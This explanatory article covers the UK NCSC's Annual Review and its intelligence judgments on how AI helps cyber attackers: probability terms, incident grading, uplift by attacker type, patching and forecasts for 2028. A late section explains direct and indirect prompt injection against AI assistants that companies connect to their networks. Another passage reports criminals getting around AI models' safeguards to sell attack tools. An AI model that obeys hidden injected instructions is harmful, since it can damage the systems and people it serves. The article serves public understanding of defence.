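# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's Annual Review and its judgments on AI in cyber attacks

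## What the Annual Review is and how the NCSC words its judgments

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's technical authority on cyber security. It was founded in 2016 and is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Its staff write security guidance, help organisations that are under attack, and judge who is attacking the UK and how. Its Annual Review is a public report on the past year's cyber threats and the NCSC's own work.

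Recent reviews include judgments on how artificial intelligence (AI) helps attackers. In the 2026 edition, as Constantin reported in *NCSC annual review* (2026), the NCSC called it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware (hostile software) in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure. Ransomware locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment, and critical national infrastructure is the systems behind essential services such as power, water, health and finance. "Highly likely" here means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The AI judgments rest on intelligence work that the NCSC publishes separately from the review.

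### The review and its yearly cycle

Each review covers 1 September to 31 August. The latest, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, appeared on 3 November 2026 and covers what the NCSC (2026) counts as its tenth year. Its incident figures stop at 31 August, so an attack from October 2026 will be counted only in the next edition. The accompanying text can cover later events. In his foreword to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), the minister Pat McFadden mentioned sanctions that the government had imposed on a Russian crime group in October, after the reporting year had ended.

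The Annual Review has forewords by a minister, the director of GCHQ and the NCSC's chief executive, a post Richard Horne has held since 2024. In the 2026 edition, the chapter *Understanding the threat* (2026) looks back over ten years and has a part on AI. Later in the edition, *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) makes the case for basic precautions, and *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme to build AI agents that detect and respond to attacks. The edition also includes case studies, one of them on the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which the UK and the EU blamed on Russia's security service.

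Horne addresses a wide public. In 2024 he wrote that the country's resilience depends on everyone, from families to large companies. At the 2026 launch he spoke mainly to executives, and Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted his warning that those who fail to act will have to explain to investors and customers why "lights aren't on". Horne complained in the 2024 review that too few organisations were following the NCSC's guidance, and the yearly report is one of his chances to change that. Because the report is meant to persuade as well as to record, its more dramatic sentences are best read with that in mind.

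The Annual Review is not where the government makes policy. In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, Jarnecki (2025), a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, called the previous edition "not a vehicle for announcing government policy" and said it should not be one. He described an agency doing what it can within a "limited mandate" of guidance, research and voluntary-sounding schemes. The 2026 edition comes closer to announcing policy than his remark would suggest. Martin describes £70 million for a new centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield. But officials had already previewed Cyber Shield in July, and the government used its budget to take up the harder question of whether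 software companies should be liable for breaches that their insecure products cause, with a plan to consult.

### The three assessments behind the AI passages

A team called NCSC Assessment writes the intelligence judgments. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and they publish some of the results as separate documents. The timeline in the 2024 review lists the first AI assessment separately, and the NCSC's press release for that review, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, refers readers to the assessment for more on AI. Readers can find a longer argument there than in the review's brief statements on AI, but the classified evidence is not published.

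The NCSC published the first assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024. It covers how AI will change the effectiveness of cyber operations over the following two years. It excludes attacks on AI tools themselves and the risks that organisations take on when they build such tools into their systems. It also assumes no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the two years, meaning an advanced system with a transformative effect on society, such as a hypothetical one that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. The NCSC added that this assumption needed continual review, since a breakthrough could matter a great deal for malware and for attacks on undiscovered flaws. Every probability in the document is conditional on the assumption, so a breakthrough would have made the forecasts inapplicable rather than wrong.

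The second, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed on 7 May 2025. It covers intrusion into computer systems and excludes wider threats that AI makes possible, such as influence operations (covert efforts to sway public opinion). It also covers the weaknesses that AI systems bring into the networks of organisations that adopt them, which fills part of the gap left in 2024. It replaces the assumption about breakthroughs with the sentence "Technical surprise is likely." If "likely" has its official meaning there, the analysts thought it more probable than not that the technology would surprise them.

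The third is the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers current trends and the outlook to 2028. The NCSC's website lists it under November 2026, the month of the latest review.

Publication dates don't reliably show when the analysts reached a judgment. Presenting the May 2025 assessment at the NCSC's yearly conference, McFadden said "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported, so a classified text existed first. Similarly, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne was already citing a judgment about AI and old technology "by 2028" in a speech in June 2026, months before the third assessment came out.

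### The steps of an attack

The analysts divide an intrusion into steps and assess how much uplift AI gives the attacker at each one. Uplift is the improvement over what the attacker could do without AI.

An attacker begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of the target's machines face the internet, what software they run and who works for the target. The next step is to get in. One way is social engineering, or deceiving the staff. Its usual form is phishing, an email that lures someone into opening a hostile file or typing a password into a fake page. Another way is to exploit a flaw in the software. The flaw is called a known vulnerability if the maker has issued a fix that the victim has not installed, and a zero-day if no fix exists yet.

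The first machine an attacker gets into is often of little value, such as a receptionist's laptop, so the attacker tries to spread from it to others on the same network until he reaches the files or controls he wants. This is called lateral movement. The last step is exfiltration, which means copying the data out. A ransomware gang may also lock the originals.

Not every attack needs all of these steps. Someone with a stolen password, for example, can often get in without exploiting a software flaw. Help with one step also need not carry over to the next. A criminal who uses AI to write flawless phishing emails gets into systems more often, but may be no better at knowing what to do once inside. In an end-to-end automated attack, software carries out the whole sequence, from first access to final goal, without a skilled person steering it.

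### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts share a scale that matches seven verbal terms to ranges of probability. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, traces it to its own work in the early 2000s. The scale now belongs to the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, oversees professional standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government. NCSC Assessment uses it for every assessment, judgment or prediction it makes. The ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The last column, calculated from those ranges, shows how many of twenty judgments using each term should come true, on average, if the analysts are well calibrated.

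| Term | Probability | Out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | 1 at most |
| Highly unlikely | about 10 to 20% | 2 to 4 |
| Unlikely | about 25 to 35% | 5 to 7 |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to just under 50% | 8 to just under 10 |
| Likely, or probable | about 55 to 75% | 11 to 15 |
| Highly likely | about 80 to 90% | 16 to 18 |
| Almost certain | about 95 to just under 100% | 19 or more |

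Analysts use words because most of their evidence is not numerical, and a figure such as 55% would make their judgments look more exact than that evidence allows. The gaps between the ranges also help avoid false precision, but they leave analysts with no term for exactly even chances.

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" to be developed in the period to 2027, which means a chance of 25 to 35%. If such an attack is developed in that time, this won't prove the judgment wrong. Events judged "unlikely" should happen about five to seven times in twenty, and an analyst whose "unlikely" events never happened would be using the wrong word. In ordinary speech, though, calling something "unlikely" comes close to saying it can be ignored, and no hospital manager should ignore a one-in-four chance of a new kind of attack.

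"Almost certain" commits the NCSC to much more. In the same document, the analysts wrote that by 2027 AI tools will "almost certainly" improve attackers' ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. That wording implies at most about a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, so a single clear failure would count heavily against them. Several failures together would be harder to interpret, because the judgments all depend on some view of how fast AI is improving. If that view is wrong, many of the judgments will be too.

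How much a judgment claims matters as much as the probability word it uses. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), a judgment should be falsifiable and should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The forecast about automated attacks meets this standard fairly well, although what counts as "advanced" is debatable. The first key judgment of May 2025, that AI will almost certainly continue to make "elements" of intrusion more effective and efficient, does less well. It claims so little that a 95% probability is easy to justify, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show it to be false.

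The official terms can also change when others report the NCSC's judgments. The NCSC described its ransomware forecast as "highly likely". The headline of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), over an Associated Press story, changed this to "will", and the story's first sentence used "will likely". On the yardstick, "likely" is one band below "highly likely", and "will" on its own does not appear. Horne himself does not always keep to the scale. At the launch he spoke of the "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, a phrase that cannot be converted into a percentage. The NCSC does use the official terms in its summary of the review's AI passage, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), where it judges AI "unlikely" to change what hostile actors want and "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale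 and efficiency of their work.

British analysts have a second scale, which rates confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low. Under the government's guidance, the rating describes how solid the basis of the judgment is, given the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. Two judgments can both be "likely" while one rests on years of good reporting and the other on guesswork. The NCSC printed no confidence ratings in its public AI assessments of January 2024 and May 2025. The common standards also call for analysts to say which earlier judgments have changed, but in May 2025 the NCSC wrote only that the new report "builds on" the old one.

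### From a report to a nationally significant incident

The review also contains incident counts, which are separate from the yardstick. The counts start with attacks that organisations report to the NCSC. Its Incident Management team picks out the reports that need its support. The NCSC tells victims that it gives priority to networks of national significance, so it takes many real attacks no further. The team then grades incidents by severity on a scale that dates from 2018. Only the NCSC and law enforcement may set the grade, not the victim, so the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* gives public bodies only the names of the categories. The NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* defines them.

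| Category | What it covers | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Lasting disruption of essential services, or damage to national security, with severe economic or social effects or deaths | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating the technical side |
| 2. Highly significant | Serious harm to central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | NCSC |
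| 3. Significant | Serious harm to a large organisation or to local or wider government; or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious harm to a medium-sized organisation; or considerable risk to a large one or to local or wider government | NCSC or law enforcement |
| 5. Moderate | An attack on a small organisation; considerable risk to a medium-sized one; or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Law enforcement |
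| 6. Localised | An attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), reporting on the 2025 review, explained that "nationally significant" means the top three categories. Category 3 includes considerable risk, so an attack can qualify before it has done serious damage.

An incident's grade depends on who the victim is and how bad the harm is or might become, not on how the attacker worked. The same ransomware, written with the same help from AI, could be a category 5 incident at a village garage and a category 3 incident at a supermarket chain. Because no category records whether the attacker used AI, even a large change in the number of nationally significant incidents does not show whether AI contributed to it.

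## Which attackers AI helps, and at which steps

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help some attackers much more than others. It sorted attackers into three groups by skill and resources, and rated how much AI would help each group in five kinds of activity over the next two years. From lowest to highest, the ratings are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

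| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Tools (malware and exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
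| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Hackers-for-hire break into systems for paying clients, and hacktivists do it for a political cause.

### Deceiving people and moving through a network

The highest rating in the table was for the help AI gives the least skilled attackers with deception. Generative AI could already hold a convincing exchange with a victim and write lure documents without the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that often give phishing away. This helps criminals who write poor English more than intelligence services that already have fluent writers.

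Novices improve "from a low base", so a large relative gain can still mean few extra victims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice used to catch one victim per thousand emails and now catches ten, while a professional goes from fifty to sixty. The novice has improved tenfold but gained nine victims, one fewer than the professional. The analysts were worried about the number of novices, because they expected a lower barrier to entry to lead to more successful break-ins to devices and accounts overall.

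The analysts expected AI to give the two skilled groups minimal uplift in lateral movement, and novices none. They thought AI was "likely" to make existing techniques more efficient, but expected that the work would still depend on human expertise. They did not explain why, but it is probably because every network is different and an intruder has to keep deciding what to try next without setting off an alarm.

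A novice who breaks into a system but can't get any further can still do harm. The NCSC's Annual Review 2024 listed "access brokers", criminals who sell a way into other people's systems, among the groups whose services hostile states can draw on. One attacker's better phishing can therefore give another attacker a way in. The analysts also judged it "likely" that AI would add to the ransomware threat, because criminals would use it to improve their access to victims.

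Exfiltration is the only activity for which all three groups got the same rating. An attacker who has broken into a company may find millions of files, and AI can summarise them quickly enough to show which are worth stealing. In the 2024 review, the NCSC called it "almost certain" that AI would also help attackers extract intelligence from data after a theft, and described states and their proxies using such data in information campaigns.

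The table does not always agree with the text below it, so it is better read as a rough ranking than as a set of measurements. For the middle group, the NCSC put "uplift" in the table for social engineering and exfiltration, but wrote in the text that most of this group would gain "moderate" uplift in both. The NCSC also wrote that any limited uplift in malware and exploit development was "highly likely" to go only to attackers who are already capable, yet in the table novices gain more from AI in this area than organised criminals do. Perhaps the analysts were thinking of simple or bought tools when they rated novices in the table, and of original development when they wrote the text.

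### Data, expertise and money

The analysts expected sophisticated uses of AI to remain limited to attackers with good training data, expertise in both AI and hacking, and plenty of money. Their main example was malware that evades security filters, which they wrote AI could generate only if it was trained on high-quality exploit data. They saw a "realistic possibility" that the most capable states had collections of malware large enough for this. This is why one entry in the table gives a probability instead of an amount of uplift.

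More advanced uses were therefore "unlikely to be realised before 2025", a forecast that covered only about eleven months of the assessment's two-year outlook. The analysts did not expect the shortage of data to last, because each successful theft would give attackers more training data, and better-trained models would make the next operation faster and more precise.

This reasoning holds only if attackers need to train their own models. For simple operations such as targeted phishing, the analysts already thought publicly available models had largely removed that need. They also saw a "realistic possibility", a chance of just under one in two, that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

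By May 2025 the NCSC judged that only highly capable states with the money, data and expertise would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It judged that most other groups were "almost certain" to concentrate on using or adapting commercial and open-source models, and that the release of capable open-source models "likely" made it easier to build similar ones. Scarce data was still a reason to expect the strongest states to stay ahead, but no longer much of a reason to expect everyone else to fall behind.

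### From skilled groups to anyone who can pay

In 2024 the analysts thought it "almost certain" that capable groups would make money from their AI tools, which would give better capability to "anyone willing to pay". They expected these groups to sell the tools as services, so that customers would not have to build their own. Criminals already sold ransomware this way, and the NCSC and the National Crime Agency had published a white paper on the trade in September 2023. The strong wording was reasonable because the forecast depended only on an existing market taking up a new product.

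In its 2024 review, the NCSC extended the same concern to companies that sell intrusion tools. It wrote that buyers could get capabilities that would otherwise take "decades to develop", and that by 2030 a market in them would put surveillance and espionage within reach of new actors. This trade did not depend on AI, but in May 2025 the analysts thought the sellers would "almost certainly" add AI to their products.

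The May 2025 assessment judged it "highly likely" that skilled criminals would try to get around the safeguards of available AI models and of AI-based penetration-testing tools, which companies buy to test their own defences. They would then sell the resulting tools as a service to novices, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists, who would use them to gather information and disrupt targets when an opportunity arose.

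The overall judgment on the spread of tools had become slightly weaker, though, dropping one band on the NCSC's probability yardstick. In 2024 the NCSC said it was "almost certain" that the trade in tools would make improved capability available to criminals and states. In 2025 it said the spread of tools was "highly likely" to give a wider range of actors access. The two claims are not identical, and reaching new kinds of attacker is harder than improving the capability of existing ones.

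In a November 2026 blog post, the NCSC described what it called "agentic offensive frameworks", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. In these programs, AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The programs' makers designed them for red teaming, in which testers attack an organisation with its permission. Attackers now combine them with cheap open models, or with commercial models they access through illegal resellers.

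Artex is the framework that has attracted the most attention. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, though the 2024 table put them in separate columns. Its use is therefore weaker evidence of who is behind an attack. A state can still be more dangerous, since it can bring expertise and money that a petty criminal lacks.

### What attackers were already doing, and which states

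In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that attackers of all types were already using AI to some degree, and it mentioned reconnaissance, phishing and coding. In that year's Annual Review, it said "many" states and criminals were using AI to increase the number and impact of attacks. The review's AI passages give no worked example and name no state. The same chapter covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea separately but does not connect any of them with AI. The NCSC described Iran as relying on less sophisticated techniques, including a great deal of targeted phishing, the kind of work its analysts expected AI to help most.

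In May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly already" using AI for reconnaissance, social engineering, basic malware, processing stolen data, researching software flaws and developing exploits. Sixteen months earlier, it had listed fewer current uses and judged AI only "likely" to help with flaws and exploits. The 2025 assessment does not discuss lateral movement.

"Almost certainly" marks even the current use of AI as a judgment, because a victim who receives a well-written phishing email usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Analysts therefore have to work from other evidence, some of it secret.

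In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), reports that AI had already been seen making intrusions more efficient and helping attackers identify weaknesses.

The 2026 review names some of the states. Constantin quoted the NCSC's judgment that by 2028 it is "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states "will routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals". States were already using AI in 2024, so the new claim is that they will do so "routinely". Without a definition of that word, it would be hard to tell in 2028 whether the forecast had come true. It could describe a state whose hackers all draft their emails with a chatbot, which would not be much of a surprise, as well as one that runs thousands of agents against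 foreign power companies.

The NCSC singled out China as the state best placed to use AI against critical national infrastructure. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quoted the judgment that China is "likely the best equipped", while Constantin reported that it "highly likely" has the intent. These judgments describe China's capability relative to other states and its intent. Neither is a probability that China will attack, and multiplying them would not produce one.

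The range of activities had also grown since 2024. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reports that the NCSC now judged it "highly likely" that AI would increase the efficiency and scale of hostile activity, including ransomware, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and social engineering. Social engineering was already near the top of the 2024 table, but exploits were near the bottom for organised criminals, so their inclusion in the 2026 list is the bigger change.

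### Existing methods and new ones

The NCSC has held throughout that AI improves existing methods of attack and does not create new ones. In 2024 it expected the threat to come from the "evolution and enhancement" of known techniques. In May 2025 it repeated this judgment for the period to 2027, calling it "highly likely". HSToday, an American homeland security news site, found the same point in the 2025 review, under a heading about AI as a "force multiplier", a military term for something that makes a force more effective. In the 2026 review the NCSC called it "almost certain" that AI would be a force multiplier.

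The incident record fits this view. Constantin reported that in the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting internet-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts, and exploiting remote services. But these categories record only how the attacker got in, so a phishing campaign run entirely by an AI agent would still count as phishing. The figure is good evidence that attackers still use familiar methods to get in, but it shows little about how much AI helped them.

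In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC wrote that AI would not create "novel threat vectors", but it also described the AI systems that organisations connect to their networks as an "additional threat vector" for attackers to exploit. The two statements are compatible if the first covers only what attackers do with AI. A company that gives an AI assistant access to its email has created a new way for attackers to get in, whether or not they use AI.

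At the launch of the 2026 review, Horne warned that the risk was rising "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can find and exploit old weaknesses at far greater scale, as Martin reported. In its November blog post, the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that the agentic frameworks exploit, and wrote that the tools these agents use offer nothing beyond a typical attacker's reach. But a framework works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns at once from its failures and costs little to run, according to Martin's summary of the post. For now, this exhaustive searching makes enough noise that defenders can easily detect it.

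### How much of an attack can run by itself

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" in the period to 2027. It added that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", meaning that people would still have to direct the attacks. That wording is firmer than the forecast, which leaves some chance that skilled people will not be needed.

The NCSC was much more confident that attackers would automate parts of an attack. It said skilled attackers would "almost certainly" continue experimenting with software that finds and exploits flaws, or that keeps changing the malware and the servers behind it to avoid detection. It considered it "highly likely" that by 2027 they would use AI-based automation to hide better and attack more targets. The NCSC called this "human-machine teaming" and expected it to make attacks harder to identify and track unless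 defenders developed effective AI assistance of their own.

The forecast on full automation could therefore hold even if attacks change a great deal. One person might run many attacks at once by approving each step while software does the rest, and each attack would still involve a human. A crude attack that ran without human help would not disprove the forecast either, because the forecast is about advanced attacks. For an advanced attack to run by itself, software would also have to handle lateral movement, the step where the analysts in 2024 expected AI to help least.

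The NCSC's language about AI's abilities has become stronger since then. In May 2025 its analysts wrote that AI would "continue" to improve elements of an intrusion. The title of its blog post from the start of December 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, suggests a sudden jump. But the title gives no probability, and the review's two main forecasts for 2028 don't establish whether AI's abilities have jumped. States could use AI routinely, and criminals could put AI-powered malware into a ransomware attack on a hospital or a power company, while a skilled person still steered every operation.

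## Software flaws, critical infrastructure and defence

In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI's most significant effect on cyber attacks would come from helping attackers find software flaws and write exploits for them. The analysts did not argue for this ranking at length, but one reason to believe it is that a phishing email has to fool someone at each new target, while an exploit for a flaw in a popular product can work on every unpatched machine that runs it.

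### The patching race

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn that the flaw exists, and the change in the software helps them find it. Every machine with the flaw stays vulnerable until its owner installs the fix. The NCSC calls this a race, in which attackers try to produce a working exploit before owners have patched.

By May 2025 attackers needed only days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, and the NCSC's analysts thought AI would "almost certainly" shorten that time further. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers need five days. A company that patches in four days is safe, while one that takes thirty is exposed for twenty-five. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the first company is exposed for three days and the second for twenty-nine. The change matters most to the first company, which used to patch just in time. The second was already exposed for weeks,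 but it will also face more attacks if, as the NCSC expected, AI increases the volume of attacks on unpatched systems.

Infrastructure operators often have good reasons to install software updates slowly. Many depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches, and they can't restart a substation's controls whenever an update arrives. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that faster exploitation of software flaws would add to the threat to critical national infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly where operational technology is less secure.

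Fast patching doesn't help against a zero-day, because there is no fix to install. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that AI would make skilled attackers better at finding zero-days if they could adapt AI models or build their own. It saw a "realistic possibility" (just under one in two) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. That probability seems low, because critical systems should become more vulnerable almost by definition if attackers improve and defences don't. Perhaps the analysts thought the most advanced attackers could already get in without AI.

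A year later the warnings were more urgent. On 22 June 2026 Horne and five other officials signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They expected frontier AI models, the most capable ones, to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They gave no probability for this. They advised patching faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting access to critical ones, disconnecting whatever does not need a connection, and rehearsing for a breach, but acknowledged that "these actions are not new".

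### The digital divide

In May 2025 the NCSC also judged that there would "almost certainly" be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and "a large proportion" that are more vulnerable. It reasoned that there was only a "remote chance" of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

The probabilities are consistent. A remote chance is at most about 5%, so the chance that access will not be universal is at least about 95%, which is where "almost certain" begins. But this shows little, because one organisation without AI tools would make access less than universal. The conclusion that a "large proportion" of systems will be more vulnerable also depends on how many organisations will go without the tools, and the analysts did not say how many they expected.

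The judgment is still plausible, because many organisations had fallen behind before AI became a factor. They also lack more than access to AI. A tool that lists two hundred flaws is of limited use to a council whose one overworked technician may not be able to fix them before the next list arrives. The analysts concluded that "cyber security at scale" would become more important. In practice, that has to include protection for organisations that cannot build their own.

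### AI systems as a way in

The NCSC judged that the spread of AI systems through the UK's technology, particularly its critical infrastructure, "almost certainly" gives attackers more places to try to get in. Companies increasingly connect these systems to their data, other software and operational technology.

The analysts listed four techniques that attackers could already use to reach other systems through an AI system connected to them. In direct prompt injection, an attacker gives a model instructions that override its intended ones. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read later, such as a document or a web page. In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component before the victim installs it. The fourth technique is to exploit an ordinary flaw in the AI system's software.

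A water company might use an AI assistant to read suppliers' maintenance reports. Someone who hides an instruction in a report may be able to influence the assistant, and the damage depends on what the company allows it to do. An assistant that can change pump settings could do far more damage than one that can only write summaries, though a summary might still mislead an engineer.

The NCSC partly blamed developers, who might release products early to beat competitors and leave security for later. It also warned about weak encryption, poor control of login details and the collection of large amounts of user data. The main judgment is a safe one, since almost any new networked system gives attackers something more to attack. The assessment doesn't estimate how much AI systems add to the danger, which is harder to judge.

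### The forecasts for 2028

Horne gave the first of the two infrastructure forecasts for 2028 in RUSI's Annual Security Lecture on 17 June 2026. According to RUSI's summary, attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology "at scale" across critical national infrastructure. But ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Horne as saying "highly likely", without "at scale". The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) also has "highly likely". The direct quotation is better evidence than the summary, so Horne probably meant a probability of 80 to 90% ("highly likely") rather than 55 to 75% ("likely").

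The missing words "at scale" matter even more. Without them, the forecast would come true if one attacker used AI to exploit one old flaw at one power company, rather than only after a broad campaign. Nobody has said how broad that campaign would have to be.

Horne was thinking of war as well as crime, and said that hostile states were already gaining footholds in infrastructure so that they could disrupt it during a conflict. His main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign against American infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that "many vulnerabilities that organizations tolerate today will be exploited in conflict tomorrow". If attackers used AI to gain such a foothold quietly through an old flaw, it would count towards the June forecast even if nothing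 stopped working, and the public might never hear of it.

The second forecast, in the November review, is that attackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. A single attack would fulfil the forecast, even if it did not cause a blackout. Critical infrastructure includes health and finance, and ransomware gangs already attack hospitals, so the uncertain part is whether they will use AI-powered malware.

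How bold the forecast is depends on what "AI-powered" means. If it covers any malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, the forecast is hard to get wrong, since the NCSC had judged in May 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to write basic malware. The forecast is much bolder if the malware has to use an AI model while it runs, for example to decide what to do next. Investigators would also find it easier to prove that malware uses a model this way than to prove that a chatbot helped write it, because the finished program may contain no trace of the chatbot.

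The November forecast covers different events from the June one, rather than being a stronger version of it. Only the June forecast would be fulfilled if a state used AI to get in through an old flaw and then waited, and only the November one if a gang got into a hospital with a stolen password and then released AI-powered ransomware. RUSI's "likely" could also lead readers to think that the NCSC had become more confident between June and November, when it had probably used the same term both times.

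The review's judgment that China is "likely the best equipped" state to use AI against critical infrastructure is more relevant to the June forecast, because criminals carry out most ransomware attacks.

The deadline is a little unclear, since "by 2028" could mean the start or end of that year. The heading of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), puts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure "within two years", which suggests late 2028. The heading also leaves out the probability and so, as newspapers did, presents a forecast as a plain statement.

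### Old weaknesses and the patch wave

Martin reported that the NCSC wrote in its 2026 review that AI "did not create these cybersecurity weaknesses" but is exposing years of technical debt. Technical debt is the problems that build up from shortcuts and postponed upgrades. At the launch Horne said that organisations had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades, by running systems their makers no longer supported and delaying replacements.

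There is good evidence for this diagnosis. The NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often got in through internet-facing applications and through flaws for which a fix had been available for some time. But the diagnosis also suits an agency that has recommended the same precautions for years, and it is slightly too simple. A flaw that nobody could find with reasonable effort did little harm, so making flaws easier to find increases the danger even when the flaws are old. The weaknesses the NCSC warns about in AI systems inside infrastructure are also an exception, because the AI introduces them.

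Before the review was published, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted a "forced correction" of technical debt in all types of software. Computer Weekly quoted his advice to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as researchers and software makers disclose newly found flaws. The Record explained that AI could quickly expose flaws that would once have taken years to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reported that software makers could at that point use powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to fix their products before the public, including attackers, had access to the models.

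By November, the wave of software fixes had begun. Horne said that major technology providers were fixing "hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update". The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. The week before the launch, governments and companies had hurried to install updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

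These figures are good news for anyone who installs the fixes, but each published fix leaves everyone else racing to patch before attackers exploit the flaw. The work of patching grows more slowly than the number of flaws because one update can fix hundreds of them, but someone still has to test the update and find a time to install it. Officials treated the surge in discovered flaws as evidence that AI was transforming cyber security, but Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

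### The defenders' advantage

The NCSC is more hopeful about the long run. In the 2026 review it wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" as AI changes cyber security. Because defenders own or run the systems under attack, they can install sensors throughout a network, change how it works and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an intruder has to explore it without attracting attention. AI could increase each of these advantages. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), introduces a blog post that the institute wrote with the NCSC. The defensive uses of AI in the post include hardening systems and detecting threats.

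The NCSC attached no term from the probability yardstick to the claim, and added that the advantage "is not a given" and requires "clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption". The claim therefore describes what defenders could achieve more than what they will. The digital divide is an obvious obstacle, since an organisation that lacks money and staff can't do much with a structural advantage.

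Defenders also don't always control the equipment they own. A hospital can disconnect a scanner, but it usually has to wait for the manufacturer to repair its software. Some operators do not know what equipment they have. SecurityBrief UK quoted a critic who pointed to a government-commissioned study of the routers and switches between office networks and operational technology. These devices routinely go unpatched because neither the office network team nor the operational technology team considers them its own. The critic argued that an AI agent can't repair a flaw in equipment that the owner has never listed.

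A RUSI guest commentary argues instead that if both sides have comparable tools for finding vulnerabilities, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something beyond AI, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and insiders. Insiders are a particular problem for the NCSC's argument because they share the defenders' knowledge of the network and much of what they do looks normal.

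### DROMOS, NERV and Cyber Shield

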